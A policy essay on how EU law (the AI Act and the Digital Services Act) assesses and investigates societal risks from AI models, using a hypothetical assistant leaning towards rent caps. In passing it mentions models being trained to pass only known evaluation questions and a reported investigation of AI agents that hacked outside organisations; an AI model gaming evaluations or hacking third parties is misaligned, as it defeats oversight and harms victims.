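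Providers have even less information about open-weight models, because people can run them without the provider knowing. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts, online "likes" and search trends as measures of use. One download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Users can also retrain the model, which may remove a lean or add a new one.

Some people are affected without using any model. If a journalist drafts an article on rents with the assistant, the assistant's slant may reach thousands of readers who have never used it. Röttger and colleagues leave such readers out of their definition of reach because otherwise almost everyone online would count. That makes sense for deciding which models to regulate, but an estimate of the effect on public opinion could be far too low if it ignored these readers.

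Tests of the model's answers still work in all these cases because they don't depend on logs. The provider can run them before release, with the kinds of instructions that publishers and schools are likely to add. If the weights are open, outside researchers can run the same tests without permission, though they still wouldn't know how many people read the answers.

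## What has the similar duty on large online platforms produced?

Since 2023, Article 34 of the DSA has required the largest online platforms to assess their effects on society at least once a year. The article expressly covers effects on elections and public debate so, unlike model providers, these companies can't argue that such effects fall outside their duty. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what companies produce when the law is clearer about what they must assess.

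### A list of risks and a threshold set by audience

The duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34(1) names four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism;
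- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

Companies must examine how the design of their platforms, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees, contributes to these risks. Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks.

| | DSA | AI Act and the Code |
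|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Services with a large enough EU audience | Providers of the most advanced models, mostly identified by training computation |
| Which risks | An open list that names four groups | Whatever meets one general definition |
| Link to advanced technology | None | The risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities |
| Market test | None | "Significant impact on the Union market" |
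| Publication | Risk assessments and audits | Summaries, where necessary |
| Data for outside researchers | A right of access under Article 40 | No equivalent right |

Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it largely avoids the AI Act's "moving target problem". The DSA's duty applies to a platform for as long as it keeps its audience, even if its technology is ten years old.

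Palumbo (2026) argues in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the difference may be smaller in practice, because "society as a whole" is broad enough to make the AI Act's list nearly open-ended too, and larger societal risks usually affect the internal market at least indirectly. This is fair as to the protected interests and the market test. But Palumbo treats high-impact capabilities mainly as a reason why a model with few customers can still pose systemic risks, not as a limit on which risks count. That limit is the main obstacle to counting the rent-cap lean as a systemic risk.

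The slanted assistant is too small to fall under the DSA, but a social network with 50 million users would be covered. If its feed favoured posts supporting rent caps, the network would have to consider the effect on civic discourse, and it would not need to compare the feed with an older one first.

### Long reports with few measurements

These services had never publicly assessed their systemic risks before the DSA, according to Open Terms Archive, which keeps copies of the reports. The first reports came out in November 2024. The audit firm KPMG (2026) counted 23 platforms and two search engines that also needed a yearly external audit as of 2025.

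*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, reviewed three rounds of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that each report was more than 100 pages long, and that the later ones were easier to read but had not meaningfully improved in content. The companies listed their risk categories and criteria, but didn't explain how they had measured risk or what level of it they would accept. For example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without giving substantive information on how it reached that rating. Facebook listed ways in which its upload filters "can" harm free expression, but didn't report how often they had.

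When the companies did publish numbers, these often measured something other than the point at issue. X reported that users appealed against about 2% of the posts it labelled as having restricted reach, and that it reversed 1% of those decisions. It took this to mean that the label was roughly 99% accurate. But few people may bother to appeal, and the figure doesn't account for posts that should have been labelled but weren't.

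ECNL also cites appeals against other moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. YouTube received 483,750 complaints and reversed 247,357 decisions (51%). TikTok received more than 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million items (roughly 43%), although it reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate.

TikTok's two figures don't necessarily conflict. If a platform removed 100 million posts and was right about 98% of them, it would still have removed 2 million by mistake, and the people who posted those would be the most likely to complain. ECNL's better criticism is that neither company seriously discussed in its risk assessment why it had reversed so many decisions or what the mistakes meant for free expression.

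The reports have been more useful on some subjects. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, by the regulation think tank CERRE, describes some evidence in them of companies joining collaborative efforts against illegal content. But it is much easier to report joining such an effort than to show how much illegal content it prevented.

### Elections and public debate

In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the civil society networks Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) studied what seven services had written about civic discourse and elections. They concluded that the reports published in November 2025 did not substantively improve on the first set.

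The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts. They rarely examined whether their own ranking systems or payments to creators made public debate worse. LinkedIn was a partial exception. It considered whether its design could worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk. The companies also treated civic discourse mainly as a matter of protecting elections from disinformation, which left out slower effects such as polarisation or the loss of minority voices. The Code's entry on harmful manipulation similarly leans towards deliberate campaigns.

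Liberties and EPD looked for three kinds of evidence that a measure had worked: a baseline (the level of the problem before the measure), an outcome indicator (such as how varied the political posts in a person's feed are), and a counterfactual (an estimate of what would have happened without the measure). They found none of them. They rated Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak" on whether outsiders could check the effectiveness of their measures. Liberties and EPD both campaign for stronger rules, and the scores are their own judgements, but anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline.

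Part of the reason is political. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA's recitals offer little detail on civic discourse because the member states disagree about what platforms should do about political speech. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between the models. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) also expresses doubt that platforms can establish comparable measures of harm on their own.

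More specific guidance has affected how companies assess risks to children. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their own procedures with those guidelines, which they hadn't done a year earlier. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site. Its auditor rejected its reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

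The assessments now also routinely cover generative AI. Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how much of the platform's synthetic content that covered.

### What regulators have done with the reports

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly overview of systemic risks with the Commission. The first appeared on 18 November 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It catalogued risks and countermeasures but expressly did not assess whether companies had complied. Liberties and EPD warn that companies could infer from this that better paperwork is enough. The Commission expected later editions to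 include more on what works as data became available, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The Board adopted its second report on 1 July 2026.

The Commission has been tougher in individual cases. On 3 December 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe scam advertisements were on Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also noted that the risk, which Meta had identified, stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

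A case against TikTok is closer to a societal-scale effect. In November, the European Commission objected in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos, such as ones about sadness or body image. Hundreds of sad videos in a row may be harmful even though a single one is harmless to most people. The preliminary findings cover TikTok's risk assessment as well as its countermeasures, so the Commission evidently expects companies to look for harm that accumulates.

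However, the harm in that case builds up within one person, so someone could in principle compare the mental health of heavy and light viewers. The rent-cap lean matters only when added up across users, and that effect is much harder to prove.

### Data for outside researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a way to check the companies' claims. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks or to judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

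AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above the search results) take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Code's entry on manipulation misses this kind of damage to local news. It is also hard to study from outside, because only Google knows how many people saw a summary and didn't click.

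Access to public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. To study something like the rent-cap lean, researchers would need vetted access to figures such as how many people in a city asked the chatbot about rents before a referendum.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

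ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that this figure leaves out some ChatGPT users, because ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. It is unclear whether the duty covers those answers. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one.

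Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT whether rent caps work. If ChatGPT searches the web, its choice of sources clearly falls within OpenAI's assessment, but OpenAI could argue that an answer drawn only from training falls outside it. The voter may not notice any difference, and a slant from training could appear in both answers. An assessment limited to search would therefore miss part of ChatGPT's effect on the voter's opinion.

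### When one assessment counts for both laws

Under recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, managing a risk under the DSA is normally presumed to count as managing it under the AI Act too. Palumbo sees this as evidence that the two laws partly cover the same risks.

The presumption avoids duplicate work, but it appears only in a recital, and Article 55 contains no such exception. It also works better for products than for models. OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT would reveal little about a school's homework helper built on the same model, or about whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

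The presumption could also carry the weaknesses of the platform reports over into how the AI Act handles effects on public debate. If OpenAI listed political slant as a "medium" risk in its DSA assessment without measuring it, the company could argue that it had nothing more to do on that risk under the AI Act.

Hacker and colleagues would accept a single assessment only if it covered how the model and the platform affect each other. Microsoft, for example, would have to examine how adding a chatbot to Bing changes how people find information, and how Bing's audience increases the effect of the model's errors. Separate assessments could miss these effects, because the model's developer may consider a modest error rate tolerable and the search engine may have no history of false answers before the chatbot is added.

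The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus gave the DSA even more priority. Hacker and colleagues read recital 15 of the proposal as leaving advance investigations of products that combine a model with a platform entirely to the Commission's DSA team. The amendments that became law in July 2026 left Article 55 unchanged, so providers still have their four duties under it when a model is built into a platform.

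### Grok's images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could use its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Users generated and spread at least 23,000 such images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, and it was still open in early December.

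As part of the case, the Commission is examining whether X prepared and submitted a specific risk assessment before adding Grok to the platform, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of three annual reports from X mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir write that the report mostly describes images made elsewhere.

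Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. X left out Grok, which later caused the harm. This omission resembles the filtering of self-identified risks under the Code, because in both cases the company first decides what belongs in its assessment.

This risk was also much easier to recognise than a political lean, because the images of children were plainly illegal and each one harmed somebody. Vergnolle reasonably asks what the DSA can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if it can't deal with this.

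The case also shows an advantage of the DSA, under which the Commission could investigate X without settling how advanced Grok was. On the level reading, the AI Act's systemic-risk duty might not cover the risk, because much weaker image models can make such pictures too. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools under the AI Act, and the ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new prohibitions are better than vigorously enforcing the existing rules.

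### Would a clearer AI Act produce better evidence?

The platforms' record suggests that a court ruling on Article 3(65) may not solve the problem. Platforms know they must assess effects on civic discourse, and they record what each user sees, yet their reports contain no baselines for civic discourse. A company has little reason to publish a number that might show its product harms public debate unless somebody requires that particular number.

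But publication has made the gaps visible. X had to publish its reports, so Vergnolle could establish that it had left Grok out. A model provider that left political slant out of its assessment would be harder to catch, since the AI Office might be the only outsider to see the document.

Political slant may also be easier to test in a model than in a social media feed. A feed depends on what each person has watched and whom they follow, so two testers rarely see the same thing. Anyone can ask an assistant the same question about rent caps hundreds of times from new accounts. The answers would provide a baseline, and a regulator could ask every large provider for the same measurement.

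## What could the AI Office find out?

A company can question its rivals' public assistants, but it can't see who uses them or read the rivals' risk assessments. The AI Office can ask every provider for both, so it is better placed to study effects that several models cause together.

Suppose three assistants all lean slightly towards rent caps. In one year, 2 million, 1.5 million and 1 million of their users ask about the subject, and one in 200 changes their mind. The companies would estimate that 10,000, 7,500 and 5,000 people had changed their minds, and each might call its own contribution minor. The AI Office could add these estimates to get 22,500, then subtract an allowance for people who use more than one assistant.

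Comparing companies would also help apply the level reading of "specific", which depends on whether a risk rises at the frontier. The AI Office could run the same test on ten models, from the weakest to the strongest. If all ten persuaded about as many people, it would be hard to call persuasion specific to high-impact capabilities. If the strongest persuaded three times as many as the rest, its provider would struggle to justify leaving persuasion out.

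The Commission can also pay for studies of the whole population, including people who never use AI. Universities can do this too, but they can't make a company reveal which version of a model people were using.

### A study of small influences that add up

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study of reach by Röttger and colleagues. They were outside experts, and the study presents their views, not the Commission's.

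The risk they describe is very close to the rent-cap lean. AI models influence what information their users see and how it is framed, which can gradually change what each person knows and believes. If millions of people use the same model, these small changes may add up to an effect on society. Röttger and colleagues give four examples:

- a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it;
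- a model that repeats gender stereotypes when it writes stories;
- a model that favours American cultural norms, which could make societies more alike and serve other groups less well;
- a model that gives misleading answers about climate change.

None of these effects requires a frontier model or a malicious user. Röttger and colleagues contrast them with dangerous capabilities, where experts disagree about both the probability and the severity of the harm. They think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but its effects are almost certainly occurring already.

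The second half of that judgement is plausible but gives little indication of how large the effects would be. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, hidden persuasion had almost no measurable effect, so an influence could be real but too small to matter. The study also quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk without discussing how a risk that any popular model can create could be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. It is a good argument for watching such effects, but it doesn't establish that Article 55 covers them.

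### Counting the users of a model

Röttger and colleagues propose three counts, each limited to people in the EU where possible:

- **Registered users** of a chatbot or other interface who send more than *N* requests to a particular model within a set period.
- **Unique internet addresses** that do the same without registration. This count is less accurate, because one person may use several addresses.
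- **Users of the programming interface** (the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model) who make more than *N* requests.

*N* should be above one, to exclude people who try a model only once, but low enough to include casual users. For programming interfaces, they prefer counting users rather than access keys or requests, since one customer may hold many keys and send millions of requests.

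Röttger and colleagues would have the publisher report too, so that its readers don't count as a single API user. The developer of the slanted assistant would report 40 million people in its own app and one API customer, and the publisher would report its 300,000 readers, for a total of 40,300,001. This counts the publisher as well as its readers, but that error is trivial. People who use the same model through two products would also be counted twice, which is a larger error, though they expect the overall error to be negligible.

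They suggest two thresholds. Companies would have to report once they served thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards classifying it as a systemic risk only at a much higher threshold, perhaps millions of users. Nobody yet has the figures to set either threshold precisely, so companies would start reporting several months before the thresholds were fixed. Reports would be monthly and could be simple spreadsheets.

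Most of this looks like little extra work, because companies that run chatbots generally track their users anyway. The legal basis is less certain. Röttger and colleagues use "provider" more broadly than the Act does, for anybody who makes a model available, including a hosting service or an employer that runs a model on its internal network. They leave open whether the Act allows such reporting at all. The Commission can question the assistant's developer, but it has no equally clear power to make the publisher count its readers.

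The counts also exclude the content of conversations, so a model with 40 million users who ask about recipes would look the same as one with 40 million who ask about politics.

### Would the duties address these risks?

Röttger and colleagues also asked whether, if a model entered the systemic-risk class partly because of its reach, its provider's duties would do anything about the risks created by that reach. They based their answer on the third draft of the Code, the latest available at the time.

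They observed that all four risks on the draft's main list came from frontier capabilities, and that some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, have little to do with bias. But they judged most duties general enough to apply to risks from reach too, and concluded that the commitments "seem compatible" with those risks. For instance, a Model Report can include tests for bias as easily as tests for dangerous capabilities.

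That is right, but a compatible duty isn't necessarily compulsory. Take the mediocre chat model that the Commission designated because of its 60 million users. If its provider signed the Code, it would have to assess whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon, which is unlikely. It could then leave political bias out of its assessment, even though that may have been the risk that prompted the designation. The final Code still allows this, although it added reach as a factor to consider.

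Röttger and colleagues also list three reasons for caution but don't weigh them against the benefits. A test based on reach would burden more companies and might draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities. Some countries see bias as a political matter rather than a safety problem. The regulator would need experts on society as well as security.

### Demanding information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand the documents that the Act requires providers to draw up. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can also demand additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Act's scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

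The Commission could ask the company behind the slanted assistant for the record of why it decided that political slant wasn't a systemic risk, any slant tests it left out of its Model Report, and its number of users in each member state. It could ask a provider whose model is used by many banks how many there are and what notice they would get before the provider withdrew a version.

A company might object that a slight political lean falls outside the Act's definition, so information about it can't be necessary. The objection is weak if the Commission wants to check the company's decision to exclude the lean, because it needs that information to do so. The company has a better argument if it never tested for a lean, because Article 91 covers information and doesn't expressly allow the Commission to order a new study.

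### Testing a model directly

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so either to investigate systemic risks at Union level or because the provider's information was insufficient to assess compliance. The first ground doesn't require any suspicion that the provider has broken the rules.

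The European Commission set out the detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may request as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights. It can set a minimum connection speed, which matters when testing one question about rents takes roughly 780 answers. It can also have the provider switch off any logging of the tests, so the company wouldn't learn which political questions the evaluators asked and couldn't train the model to do well on those alone.

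With this access, evaluators could find out where a model's lean comes from. If the model still leans without the app's hidden instructions, the cause is probably in its training. Outsiders who can use only the finished assistant can't remove those instructions to check.

Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model but not to its users. Neither the article nor the detailed rules mention users' conversations. Evaluators could recruit volunteers to measure how persuasive the model is, but they would need an Article 91 information request to learn how many real users ask about rents.

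The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This check is sensible, but it could rule out some of the best candidates. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considered the supply of qualified independent evaluators already thin.

### Alerts and complaints

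The scientific panel can prompt an investigation with a "qualified alert". Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, it needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The article's title refers to systemic risks, but the first ground refers only to "risk", so the panel arguably doesn't have to settle what "specific" means in the definition of systemic risk before issuing an alert.

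A gradual effect could still fail the test of being concrete and identifiable. A general worry that AI narrows public debate would not pass, but a study showing that one named model leans the same way on housing in 15 languages might. The panel's alerts can include information it has gathered on its own initiative, so it could base an alert on academic research.

An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The European Commission lists "emergent systemic risks" among the members' areas of expertise, but most of the other areas are technical, such as cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. One member, Walter Quattrociocchi, has warned that experiments on single conversations may understate the influence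 of AI. But a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 was about loss of control, the monitoring of models and AI that improves itself.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, as Mätzler reports. These differ a lot in what they could reveal about a slow effect:

- A user sees only their own conversations, so a complaint about one slanted answer would prove little. Several thousand complaints about the same subject would be a reason to test it.
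- A publisher that builds on the model can compare thousands of answers and might notice that its tool keeps putting one side first.
- An employee may know that the company ran a slant test and left the result out of its report. No outsider could discover that by questioning the model.

### Corrective measures and fines

Article 93 is mainly for correcting problems rather than finding them. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation. Oddly, the same clause doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission may request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

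A lean that changes the minds of 10,000 people across the EU would probably not meet that standard. Three models that all leaned the same way before a close national vote might meet it, if the evaluators could show that the models had persuaded readers.

The Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the copy of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. Before it requests any measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments binding, much as it does in competition cases. Such commitments could produce unusually good evidence. For example, the assistant's provider could commit to correcting the lean in a staged release and sharing the results with the AI Office.

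Fines help the AI Office indirectly, by making companies' answers more reliable. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets the same 3% ceiling for breaking the rules and for supplying misleading information. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failing to answer a request, but the Act's text doesn't.) If a company's test showed a slant and the company denied finding one, it would therefore risk as large a fine as if it had ignored its duty to assess the risk.

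The time limits for fines suit slow effects fairly well. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. A request for information restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. But the Commission can order interim measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, and a lean that takes years to have an effect would hardly ever pose such a risk.

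### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler reports that providers in the systemic-risk class received additional questions about Article 55.

Commission Vice-President Virkkunen described the subjects of the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of the most advanced providers received no security questions because the Commission had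 already been in close contact with them.

None of the published accounts mentions a question about elections, public opinion, discrimination or jobs. The question about monitoring comes closest. A company that monitors only for hackers and propaganda accounts would have to describe a system that can't detect a political lean in its model's ordinary answers, and the AI Office could then ask why.

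Events probably influenced the choice of subjects. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Regulators are likely to deal with hacks first, because a hack has a victim who can complain, while a gradual change in opinion usually does not.

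The AI Office can get information through technical talks with providers as well as through formal requests. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office may have raised societal risks in such talks, but the public would have no way of knowing.

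### Thirty-six people

The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it supervises ten companies and each assesses four specified risks, it has fewer than one person per assessment, even with nobody assigned to effects on democracy or jobs.

Christoph compares the AI Office unfavourably with the Commission's DSA team, which had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The team opened its first case against X within months of the DSA's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph also cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

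The AI Office can contract out some of the work. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents, and the Office could hire a polling company or a university department in the same way. Its own staff would still have to choose the questions and decide what the results mean for Article 55. They would need to understand public opinion and labour markets as well as machine learning.

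### A realistic programme of evidence

The steps below are roughly in order of cost to the AI Office.

| Step | What it could show | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of decisions | Why each company kept or dropped risks to society | Article 91 | Reasons, not effects |
| Quarterly reach figures | How many people use each model in each country | Article 91 for developers; voluntary for hosts and product makers | Nothing about what people ask |
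| Counts from usage logs | How many people ask about a contested subject | Article 91, arguably | Companies do the counting |
| Common slant test | Whether several models lean the same way | None needed for public versions; Article 92 for deeper access | Text, not changes of mind |
| Standing population survey | Whether users' and non-users' views drift apart | None needed, since taking part is voluntary | Can't establish the cause |
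| Coordinated trial | Whether correcting a lean changes opinions | Agreement, or commitments under Article 93 | Expensive, and covers one subject at a time |

The AI Office could start with a letter asking every provider in the class which risks to democracy, employment and minorities it had considered, and why it had excluded any of them. Comparing the replies would be informative even without new data. If eight companies had tested for political slant and two had never thought of it, the Office could ask those two to justify the omission.

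Quarterly figures on reach would take less work than the monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose. They would be frequent enough to track effects that take years, but not to catch a surge of questions before a referendum. It isn't clear that Article 91 allows a standing duty to report, since each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. But the implementing regulation provides for sharing information in "real or near real-time", so the Commission evidently expects to receive some data continuously.

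Counts from companies' logs would fill the biggest gap in the reach figures. The AI Office could give every company the same instructions for recognising a conversation about housing policy and ask only for totals by country, so users' conversations would stay with the company. A company could refuse, arguing that this is new research rather than existing information, and the AI Office would have trouble checking totals it couldn't reproduce. For ChatGPT, the DSA's data access rules might let outside researchers do some of the checking.

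### The common slant test

A shared test is probably the best value of the six. It could start at once with publicly available models, and it would reveal a lean that several models share, which no company is likely to report on its own.

Suppose the test covers 20 policy questions in 24 languages and collects 780 answers per question in each language from each of ten models. That makes about 3.7 million answers. Judging them would cost more than generating them, because short answers need little computing time. If another AI model did the first sorting and two people each spent two minutes checking 1% of the answers, they would need about 2,500 hours in total, or a year's work for one and a half people. That is a lot for a unit of 36, but the work would be easy to contract out.

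The AI Office would have to decide what counts as balanced, and governments would object to some of its decisions. It could reduce the problem by having people on both sides of each issue approve the questions and the scoring, and by publishing results without a pass mark. It should also keep some questions secret and replace the others regularly, or companies would learn to balance only the answers that somebody checks.

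The same approach could work for markets. The AI Office could have each model value the same 500 companies and then measure how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If the correlation were high, financial supervisors would know that funds using different models might still act alike. They would still have to ask the funds to find out how many follow a model's advice.

### Surveys and trials

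A standing survey of 2,000 people in each member state would have 54,000 participants. With four rounds a year at an assumed €10 per interview, it would cost about €2.2 million a year. If half of the participants used AI assistants, the survey could detect a gap between users and non-users as small as about 3 points on a 100-point scale in one country, and about 0.6 points across the EU. The assumed effect of the rent-cap lean, 0.5 points, would be slightly too small to detect even with the whole sample.

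The survey would be more useful for detecting larger changes, such as a steady decline in the number of people who read local news or who can name an argument against their own view. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys as a way to measure reach because people rarely know which model they use, but that matters less in a survey that asks mainly about opinions and habits. Participants could also agree to let their provider confirm which model they used.

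A trial should come last, and only on subjects where the cheaper steps have found something. If the slant test showed that every model treats rents evenly, there would be no reason to recruit 78,400 people to study the effect of a lean. If it showed that three models lean the same way, the AI Office could ask all three companies to correct the lean for a random half of their consenting users in the same month. Someone who switched between the three assistants could still end up in both groups, so the companies would need a way to put each person in the same group on all three, without sharing more personal data than necessary.

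The survey is one of the more expensive steps, but it should start early because the AI Office can't go back and ask people what they thought about rents before they began to use an assistant. Other evidence lasts longer. The Office can request old documents for years, and it can retest an old model if the provider has kept it.
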